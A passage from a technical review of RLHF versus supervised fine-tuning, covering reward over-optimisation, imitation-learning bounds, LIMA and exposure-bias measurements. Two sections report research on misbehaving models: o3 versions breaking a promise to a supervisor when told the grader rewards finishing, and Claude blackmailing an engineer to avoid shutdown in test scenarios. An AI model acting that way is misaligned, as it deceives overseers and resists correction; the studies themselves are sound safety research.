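The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two formulas, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The second formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training the policy. Both curves rise, peak and fall, and setting their derivatives to zero locates the peaks. The gold score returns to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-$n$, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

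More comparisons and larger reward models raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the reward but did not over-optimise more.

Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Then the expected true score of a response with proxy score $s$ is

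$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true} \mid s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

With equal variances, the true score would rise half as fast as the proxy score, but it would not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either the noise is of a different kind or something else must be happening.

A likely candidate is a change in the responses that the reward model scores. It learns from comparisons of text by earlier models, but then scores text by a policy that training has changed, as happened with the hotel passage that BLEURT scored so highly. Ziegler and colleagues warned of this shift in 2019. Although RLHF reduces the policy's exposure bias, it creates a problem much like the one in the first argument against SFT, because the reward model must now score unfamiliar text.

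### Stopping early, asking again and checkable rewards

The KL penalty is the most common of developers' three main remedies, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Its effect was like that of stopping the training early. They add that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early is still useful, but developers have to find the point where the score peaks, which takes more labels when real people replace the gold model.

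The right stopping point also depends on how much human data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. Up to small corrections, it is

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the braces reflects a simple fact about selection. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. Experiments with a 70B gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted pattern closely. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the returns to more data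 are small. If $p$ is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 11%.

This limit applies when the developer chooses comparisons without knowing anything about the quality of the responses. The second remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of the newest policy's responses, so that the reward model learns about the text it has to score. This resembles DAgger, with a judge in place of the expert. Ziegler and colleagues compared this with training the reward model once, on the original model's outputs. For summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons about two thirds of the time, but fresh comparisons made no difference on the style tasks. With continuous collection, bad labels often reached the reward model before anybody had checked them. Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches for this reason.

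The third remedy is a reward that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, presents this as a further stage of training after preference tuning. Such a reward cannot replace human judgement for most of what people asked of InstructGPT, because about 57% of the prompts were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

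A model can also learn to pursue an automated grader's approval as a goal in itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

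| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 other coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, while preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

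The study compares points within one training run, so it does not show that a model trained only on demonstrations would do better. It also does not test a reward model trained on human preferences, but the concern applies to any reward. Whenever the grader is right, a policy that produces whatever the grader scores highly gets the same score as one that does what the developer intends, so the reward does not favour the second.

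## The case that supervised training on demonstrations is enough

A learned reward brings its own problems, so developers have good reason to ask whether careful supervised training is enough without one. The case that it is rests on theoretical criticism of the exposure-bias argument and on experiments in which models performed well after training on a small set of well-chosen demonstrations.

### Exposure bias as a failure to generalise

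Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, points out that the use of true prefixes in teacher forcing follows from maximum likelihood and the chain rule. A developer who only wants to make the demonstrations as probable as possible therefore has no use for prefixes that the model wrote. With enough capacity, a model trained this way can match the distribution of its training data, and it would then write the same kinds of prefix as people do. Schmidt attributes any remaining errors in use to a failure to generalise from the training examples.

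Critics of teacher forcing judge the failure by some standard other than likelihood, but they rarely state it. Held-out likelihood cannot be that standard because it does not distinguish nonsense from good sentences that are missing from the test set. If a model puts 1% of its probability on "I don't know" repeated three times, its test score falls by the same amount as if it had put that 1% on a sensible new sentence.

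Schmidt sees the proposed remedies, including scheduled sampling, as regularisation, meaning changes to training that stop a model from fitting its examples too closely. The captioning experiment described earlier partly fits this view, since even random wrong words raised the score a little. Schmidt also complains that researchers had never separated exposure bias from an ordinary poor fit, and that their only evidence that the bias had shrunk was small improvements in held-out likelihood.

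The argument changes the diagnosis, but a model that generalises badly from human prefixes to its own will still write bad text. If poor generalisation is the cause, though, training on generated prefixes is just one possible remedy, and more demonstrations or a better model should also help. Schmidt did not conclude that maximum likelihood training is enough. The paper's own method is a form of reinforcement learning that stays close to maximum likelihood, and it generalised better than earlier remedies for exposure bias.

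### In the worst case, asking the expert does not help

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound seems to imply that errors grow because the demonstrations are fixed, and that DAgger solves the problem. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked whether any learner could avoid quadratic growth. They studied tasks with $S$ possible states, where knowing the right action in one state gives no hint about another, so the learner can only look up what the expert did. After $n$ demonstrations, the learner has about an $S/n$ chance at each step of being in a state it has no record for. Substituting this for $\epsilon$ gives a loss of about $ST^2/n$.

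They then proved that every method loses at least this much on some task, up to a constant factor, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does. In a state that never came up during training, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads, and a task can be designed so that the learner loses all the remaining reward whenever it reaches such a state. DAgger's better guarantee applies when the expert could recover from a mistake with little loss, which is impossible in the worst-case tasks.

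Rajaraman and colleagues also noticed that behaviour cloning needs only a single demonstration to perform perfectly on the task that Ross and Bagnell had used to show quadratic growth. The task shows how much damage an error rate of $\epsilon$ can do, but it doesn't show that a learner who copies the expert would have that error rate.

A lookup table, however, is a poor stand-in for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prefixes, and no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of them, so $ST^2/n$ is far too large to be informative. Language models can generate text only because what they learn about one prefix carries over to others. A useful theory of text therefore needs some other measure of how much the model has to learn.

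### A guarantee with no term for length

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) counts policies instead of states. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the model can represent, one for each setting of its parameters, and suppose for simplicity that $\Pi$ is finite, with size $|\Pi|$. The demonstrations come from an expert policy $\pi^*$, and the main assumption is that $\pi^*$ is in $\Pi$.

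Those who think SFT is enough start by arguing that the next-token loss, summed over a response, is already an objective for whole sequences. SFT picks the distribution over complete responses, among those the model can represent, that makes the demonstrations most probable. Each demonstration counts as one observation, regardless of its length.

To measure how close the trained policy $\hat\pi$ comes to the expert, they use the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over responses, it is

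$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_y \Big(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\Big)^2$$

The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over responses is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they have no response in common. If an expert always writes the same response and the model writes that response 90% of the time, the squared distance is about 0.103. For any expert who always writes the same response, the squared distance is at least the chance that the model's response differs from the expert's anywhere.

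The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ demonstrations,

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The proof is short enough to give in full:

1. Take a candidate policy $\pi$ whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is $d$. Averaged over the expert's responses, the ratio $\sqrt{\pi(y)/\pi^*(y)}$ is exactly $1 - d/2$.
2. Multiply these ratios over $n$ independent demonstrations. The average of the product is $(1-d/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nd/2}$.
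3. Training picks the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. Since the expert is in $\Pi$, a candidate can win only if it makes them at least as probable as the expert does, which means that the product is at least 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most $e^{-nd/2}$ reaches 1 with probability at most $e^{-nd/2}$.
4. There are at most $|\Pi|$ candidates, so the chance that any candidate at distance $d$ or more wins is at most $|\Pi|e^{-nd/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $d$ gives the bound.

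No step of the argument depends on response length. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, the squared distance is at most 0.0037, whatever the response length.

A small distance also limits how much reward the model can lose. For any reward $r$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - D_H(\hat\pi,\pi^*)$$

This is because two expected rewards can differ by at most the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, which is at most $D_H$. In the example, $D_H$ is about 0.06, so if the expert's responses satisfy people 80% of the time, the model's satisfy them at least 74% of the time. The same limit holds for every reward in this range, including rewards nobody has written down. If the expert always answers a given prompt the same way, Foster and colleagues prove a tighter limit of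 $4D_H^2$, or about 1.5 percentage points here.

This does not contradict the quadratic bound. An error rate of $\epsilon$ per token can mean that a share $\epsilon$ of responses is wrong from start to finish, or that a share of up to $T\epsilon$ each contain a mistake. The quadratic bound allows for the second possibility. At an error rate of 0.001, spread evenly, about 10% of 100-token responses contain a mistake, but 63% of 1,000-token responses do. Foster and colleagues limit the share of responses with any mistake, and this limit is the same at both lengths. If the errors are spread evenly, the error rate per token must therefore fall as responses get longer, which is possible because longer demonstrations give the model more tokens to learn from.

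### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds only if the model uses the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. If each position had separate parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range, which it does when the whole response gets a single score but not when every token gets its own. For an expert that always answers the same way, the limit on lost reward grows with length as follows.

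| Reward | Same parameters at every position | Separate parameters at each position |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole response | No growth | In proportion to $T$ |
| A score for every token | In proportion to $T$ | In proportion to $T^2$ |

Rajaraman and colleagues studied the case in the bottom right cell, where DAgger can help if mistakes are easy to repair. For the left column, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of querying the expert improves on behaviour cloning across all sets of policies. People vary in how they answer, which makes imitation harder. This variation can make the number of demonstrations needed grow with $T^2$ when every token is scored, even if all positions share parameters, but the number still does not grow with $T$ when the whole response gets one score.

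DAgger can still outperform behaviour cloning on particular problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action makes up for a wrong first action. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger only has to learn the correction. This advantage does not come from the task's length, since the task has only two steps.

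The bound is also far too loose to predict how well a real model will do, so the theorem is better evidence about how errors scale with length than about how large they are. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent so many policies that $\log|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion, and no developer has that many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues extend the result to infinite sets of policies by counting how many policies are needed to approximate all the others, but for some kinds of model that number depends on length.

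Training must also come close to the lowest possible loss. For imperfect training, Foster and colleagues add twice the excess loss to the bound, summed over the whole response. On a response of 1,000 tokens, an excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 1, which contributes 2 to the bound. The squared Hellinger distance can never exceed 2, so the bound then guarantees nothing. The guarantee fails in the same way on the star-graph task described earlier. A model that guesses among five arms has a loss of $\log 5$, or about 1.6, on every path, however well it predicts the remaining nodes.

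Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy expert networks with the same architecture, so the learner could always represent the expert's policy. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the lost reward hardly changed as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps. But in the test closest to text, a small transformer learning to close nested brackets in the right order lost more reward on longer strings. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer strings require a more complex expert and hence a larger $\Pi$. In support, they report that a rough measure of the expert's complexity, based on the size of its weights, grew with string length.

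For language models in general, they expect error growth to come from the architecture, the data or the optimisation, not from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. They cite LeCun's exponential argument as an example of the opposite view.

### When the model cannot match the expert

The most troublesome assumption is that the model can represent the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block, Foster and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when this assumption fails.

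Supervised training on demonstrations often fails when a small model imitates a large one. If the large model can multiply six-digit numbers in a single step and the small one has too few layers to do so, no setting of the small model's parameters will reproduce the large model's answers. A human expert may also use information that the model never receives. For example, a contractor asked who was mayor of a small town in 1931 might check the town's records, while the model has only the prompt and what is stored in its parameters. More demonstrations of the same kind do not solve either problem.

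Minimizing the log loss can then lead to the wrong model, as an invented example shows. Suppose the expert has one correct response for each prompt, and training must select one of two models. Model A reproduces the expert perfectly on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.37. Model B gives every correct token a probability of 0.991 on every prompt. The average loss per token is 0.010 for A and 0.009 for B, so maximum likelihood selects B whatever the response length or amount of data.

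| Response length in tokens | Fully correct responses, model A | Fully correct responses, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 91% |
| 100 | 99% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.01% |

A has a higher log loss than B because A is very wrong on a few prompts, and the penalty for those prompts grows with every token. B is slightly wrong everywhere, which adds little loss per token but puts an error in almost every long response. If only correct complete responses were rewarded, A would earn more than B at every length in the table. So when a model cannot match its demonstrations, the arguments about accumulating errors and the wrong objective are about the same failure.

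Rohatgi and colleagues measure this kind of damage with an approximation factor, $C$. It compares the trained model with the best model available:

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(\pi,\pi^*) + \text{an error that vanishes with more data}$$

If $C$ is a constant, a class that contains a good model will yield a fairly good one at any length. For the ordinary next-token loss, $C$ grows at least in proportion to $T$, and in the worst case it is unbounded, because a model that gives zero probability to a single demonstrated token has infinite loss. A developer copying another model can prevent this infinite loss by mixing a little of the teacher's probability for each token into the student's during training. This brings $C$ down to roughly $T$, but it requires the teacher's probabilities, which human demonstrators cannot supply.

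Changing the loss for each token does not help much. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any objective that adds up separate losses for each token, $C$ grows at least in proportion to $T$, even with unlimited data. They acknowledge two limitations. The proof uses a model with separate parameters at each position, unlike a transformer, and the best policy available to that model is within a squared distance of only $2^{-T}$ of the expert. For a response of 100 tokens, multiplying that squared distance by 100 gives about $10^{-28}$, which is too small to notice. The theorem therefore shows that such objectives cannot avoid this growth, but not that the growth does practical harm. A separate result for the ordinary log loss is stronger evidence of harm, because it shows that errors can grow with length from a modest starting gap until the model is useless, as they do for model B.

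In principle, the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the problem. A method from statistics called the $\rho$-estimator keeps $C$ constant by comparing whole responses under pairs of models and capping how much any one response can count. In the example, it would choose A, because the 1% of bad prompts could no longer outweigh the rest. But the method is impractical for large models, because it has to search for a policy that compares well with every other policy in the class.

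A faster method probably cannot do much better than next-token prediction in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for a simple family of models with fixed features, assuming that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. In that problem, a solver sees many strings of bits, each labeled with whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd or even. Some labels are wrong, and the solver has to find the set. If the assumption holds, no efficient algorithm keeps $C$ constant or close to it. The proof does not rule out factors such as $\sqrt{T}$, and for a vocabulary of two tokens they found an efficient algorithm that divides the factor by any chosen constant. The result also does not apply when the learner can see the expert's token probabilities.

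These results weaken the case for stopping at SFT, because real models never match their demonstrators exactly, but they do not prove that training on the model's own outputs would solve the problem. The linear barrier also applies to Ross and Bagnell's method of training a separate policy for each step, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid it.

### A thousand examples

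Even where the guarantees hold, they ensure only that the model will be about as good as its demonstrators. The second argument for RLHF therefore still applies, unless the demonstrations are already as good as anybody could want. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to get close to that quality with only 1,000 examples. They used these to fine-tune Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with the ordinary supervised loss and no reinforcement learning.

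"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a model, LIMA, on 1,000 demonstrations. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, 200 were written for the paper, and 50 were adapted from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts covered a wide range of subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 new prompts, people judged LIMA's response at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. They did so 58% of the time against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

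Zhou and colleagues designed the experiment to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a few good examples should be enough. The researchers took the results as strong support for the hypothesis.

The comparison with DaVinci003 does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models were pretrained differently. Figures that count ties in LIMA's favour also make it look stronger than it was, since people strictly preferred GPT-4's response 57% of the time. The comparison with Alpaca is fairer, because Zhou and colleagues trained the same 65B LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and people tended to prefer LIMA. In smaller experiments with a 7B model, filtering the examples for quality raised the average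 grade by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did not.

Human judgement of whole responses played a large part in LIMA's success. For the Stack Exchange examples, the team took the top answer to each question and required a score of at least ten from the site's users, which amounts to applying a reward before training begins. They also found that held-out likelihood did not track the quality of the model's responses, so they chose the final version by hand, using 50 development prompts. OpenAI's researchers had the same problem with the SFT models for InstructGPT. LIMA therefore supports supervised training as a method, but also the complaint that likelihood is a poor measure of what people want.

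The small dataset left gaps, with only 13 training examples that dealt with harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when that intent was implicit. In a separate check, 6 of 50 ordinary responses failed to do what the prompt asked.

### What later work made of the hypothesis

Later researchers disagreed about the hypothesis partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced those words with a measurement. They look for the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task using a pretrained model, without counting the size of the model itself. The program may contain compressed training examples, changes to the model's parameters or a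 prompt, and its length measures how much information the model still lacked. The true minimum can't be computed, so they report the shortest programs they could find.

They tested three open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. Programs of at most 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. This supports a version of Zhou and colleagues' claim and suggests why counting parameters exaggerates how much fine-tuning has to learn. If fine-tuning only had to choose among programs of that size, $\log|\Pi|$ in the Hellinger bound would be about 830,000 instead of 78 billion, though that is still far too large for LIMA's 1,000 examples to identify the right program.

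The same measurements count against the idea that post-training adds little. Reaching the best scores with a model that had only been pretrained usually took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. Post-training thus made it easier to reach scores that were already possible after pretraining. This helps explain why earlier critics, whom Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, found that scores on many tasks keep rising with much more fine-tuning than LIMA used.

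Reasoning is the most likely exception to the hypothesis. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews evidence that much of the difference between pretrained and chat-tuned models lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, which short prompts or a few well-chosen examples can change. Its own experiments suggest that reasoning ability is less superficial.

### Which demonstrations generalise

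The Hellinger bound covers only prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and a deployed model receives many others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied how well supervised training carries over to new situations. They used fictional scenarios in which the company's model, Claude, could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Most of their experiments used SFT because it let them try many datasets quickly, and they report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

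The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4 on three such tests.

| Additional supervised training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
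| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every response in the second row showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the test, but the improvement was small. Responses that also explained the reasons for the behaviour worked much better. The advice data in the last row looked least like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, but a small amount of it was enough. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, the researchers used supervised learning for this dataset too.

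The quality of the responses mattered more than the quality of the prompts. Claude drafted each response in the advice data, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. When the team left out the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to 19%. Using a learned reward, the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training, to select responses for the second row gave a worse result than 15%, probably because that model judged this kind of situation poorly.

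Training on scenarios close to the test also carried the risk that good test results would hide misbehavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues do not offer their datasets as a replacement for reinforcement learning. When they ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model, the versions that started with better supervised training kept their lead, and their behaviour continued to improve. They also doubt that such data would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward later in training.

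## Whether errors accumulate in practice

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound limits how fast errors can accumulate, but finding the actual rate in a real language model requires measurement. Studies from 2019 to 2022, on models that are tiny by today's standards, reached conflicting results. Newer evidence from models that work through hundreds of steps suggests a kind of accumulation that did not appear in the kart example.

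### Swapping the model's prefix for a real one

If exposure bias does serious harm, a model should write better after a prefix from a real document than after a prefix it wrote itself. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this with a transformer trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. They gave the model the first 20 words of an article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 words that came either from the same article or from the model. The model then wrote 20 more words, and the team compared the two sets of continuations:

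$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{\text{score after real prefixes}}{\text{score after the model's own prefixes}}$$

The score in the table below is BLEU, computed against 10,000 real passages. A ratio of 1 means the source of the prefix makes no difference. If errors accumulated, the ratio would be above 1 and would rise with the length of the prefix. For comparison, the bottom row replaces the model's own prefixes with real text in shuffled order.

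| Prefix length in words | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own prefixes | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 0.998 | 1.001 |
| Shuffled prefixes | 1.059 | 1.070 | 1.082 | 1.093 | 1.102 |

The model's own prefixes did no measurable harm. Four other automatic scores gave ratios between 0.999 and 1.008, and prefixes of 100 words gave similar results.

BLEU is a crude measure of this. Shuffling turns the prefix into nonsense, yet it changes the ratio by only 6% to 10%. A continuation could contradict the start of the article without lowering its score, as long as its phrases sounded like Wikipedia. He and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, EB-C, which compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the true ones. The true probabilities are unknown for human text, so they generated an artificial dataset with a 16-layer model and trained a 4-layer model on it.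 They then divided the small model's average error after its own prefixes by its average error after the large model's prefixes.

This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.03, with no upward trend, while shuffled prefixes raised it to nearly 1.9. The small model was a poor copy of the large one. On real Wikipedia text, it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 84 words at each step, compared with 24 for the large model. It made many errors, but hardly more after its own text than after real text.

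He and colleagues also found that models can recover from a bad start. They gave the Wikipedia model a shuffled prefix and scored its output only after it had written for a while. The longer they waited, the smaller the damage. They called this self-recovery and suspected that it stops small errors from building up. Human raters also found little difference in quality, scoring continuations of 60-word prefixes at 3.61 out of 5 when the prefix was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. Ratings of how well a continuation fitted its context differed by about 3%, and neither gap clearly grew with prefix length.

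A model can have a ratio near 1 and still produce poor text. He and colleagues point out that a model that ignored its prefix and drew words at random by frequency would pass the test easily. They also tested ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing to produce text that a second network couldn't tell from real text. It mostly did better after its own prefixes than after real ones, so by this measure it had no exposure bias. Its developers acknowledged, however, that its text was worse than that of models trained by maximum likelihood.

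### Measuring errors against an oracle

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion using the language of imitation learning. They needed an expert who could give the right probabilities after any prefix, and used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as an approximate "oracle". The model's error on a token is the KL divergence from the oracle's probabilities to the model's. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error per token after prefixes from the oracle's side, and let $R$ be the total error over $l$ tokens when the model continues its own text. The excess accumulated error is

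$$\text{excess} = \frac{R - l\epsilon}{l\epsilon} \times 100\%$$

The excess is zero if the model's own prefixes cause no additional error. An excess of 39% means the model's error per token is on average 1.39 times as large on its own text, so the measure is closely related to EB-C.

The experiment used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The model received the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and continued each one up to a length of 512 tokens. The total error grew almost quadratically with length. The size of the excess error and the amount of repetition both depended heavily on the decoding method. Repetition was measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and human text scored 0.03.

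| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that make up 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that errors do accumulate and that this explains the poor text GPT-2 produces under greedy decoding. They also show that held-out likelihood fails to detect the accumulation. Likelihood's correlation with the error was 0.9997 when the prefixes were real text, but only 0.40 when the model had generated them.

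These percentages are smaller than the term "near-quadratic" suggests. If errors accumulated as fast as the bound allows, the excess over 512 tokens would be about 51,000%, but with plain sampling it was 39%. The excess rose to that value in a roughly straight line, which implies that the error per token at the end of the text was about 1.8 times what it was at the start. The increase would be far larger for a model that goes wrong once and never recovers.

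### Why the two studies disagree

Text length accounts for some of the disagreement, because a slow increase in error over 500 tokens is easy to miss in the first 60. On the same straight line, the error after 60 tokens would be only about 9% above its starting value. He et al. found an increase of 1% to 3% over that length, using a different measure of error, so the two results are closer than their conclusions suggest.

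The two measures also define error differently. The distances in EB-C have an upper limit, so no single token can contribute much. KL divergence has no upper limit, so one token with high probability under the oracle and almost none under the model can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. A few bad passages can therefore produce most of the excess error.

A larger problem is that Arora and colleagues appear to have tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning it on Wikipedia, since they describe its performance on that dataset as "zero-shot". The oracle was fine-tuned on Wikipedia, so some of what they count as error is the difference between Wikipedia and general web text. If a model starts from a Wikipedia passage and drifts towards the style of a web page, its measured error will grow even if it reproduces its own training data well. He and colleagues avoided this problem by training the small model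 on text from the same source that they later compared it with.

A fine-tuned GPT-2 is also a doubtful oracle on strange text, because it was trained by teacher forcing, like the model it is supposed to correct. If teacher forcing makes predictions unreliable after unfamiliar prefixes, the oracle's predictions are unreliable there too. In one greedy continuation, GPT-2 kept repeating "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans". A person would not write that sentence a fifth time, but another GPT-2 might well give it a high probability, and the loop would then count as nearly free of error. After other odd prefixes, both models' predictions may be unreliable, and every difference between them counts as error in the model being tested. The measured excess could therefore be too low or too high. In the artificial dataset of He and colleagues, the large model's probabilities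 are correct by definition after any prefix, but the "author" is a network rather than a person.

The excess also depends on the decoding method, ranging from 25% to 70% for the same model parameters. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence for exposure bias, since decoding changes the prefixes but not the error after real prefixes. But even a perfect model of human text would write unusual prefixes under greedy decoding, because people don't always choose the most predictable word. At least part of the 61% therefore comes from the decoding method, and a developer can remove that part without further training.

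Neither measure captures the errors that readers would mind most. Sampling at temperature 1.2 had the smallest excess error, but the published example of its output describes General Grant's arrest at a "Battle of Camp Amish" that never took place.

### Translation outside the training domain

Wang and Sennrich found a setting where the harm was easier to see. They trained German–English translation systems on medical texts, then tested them on other medical texts and on four unfamiliar kinds: IT material such as software manuals, law, the Koran, and film subtitles. Two native German speakers with English training looked for hallucinations, which are translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. A line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", a warning found on medicine packets.

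The team then applied minimum risk training to two baselines. One used label smoothing, which keeps a model from becoming too certain about single words.

| Training | Hallucinations outside the domain | BLEU outside the domain | BLEU on medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 35% | 9.7 | 58.3 |
| The same, then minimum risk | 29% | 10.2 | 58.4 |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 33% | 11.2 | 58.9 |
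| The same, then minimum risk | 26% | 12.0 | 58.8 |

On medical texts, the baselines hallucinated in only 1% to 2% of translations, so there were very few hallucinations to fix. This fits the results of He and colleagues, who prompted a model trained on Wikipedia with the openings of Wikipedia articles, which are close to its training data.

To look for the mechanism, Wang and Sennrich also measured the probability that the model gave to each word of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. For texts outside the domain, the baseline gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few words. After that, it gave the words of both sentences about the same probability. Once a translation had begun like a medicine leaflet, the next words apparently depended mostly on the English already produced and little on the German. Minimum risk training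 widened the gap in probability between the correct and random sentences at later positions.

Searching harder for the most probable translation produced more hallucinations. With greedy decoding, 27% to 28% of the baselines' out-of-domain translations were hallucinations, compared with 37% to 39% with a beam of 50 candidates. The fault therefore lies in the model's probabilities rather than in the search. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of training on the model's own prefixes from the effect of the sentence-level score.

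### When a model's context contains its own mistakes

The models in these studies wrote a few hundred tokens at most. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how many steps a modern model can carry out before it makes a mistake, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total.

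All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this first test, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

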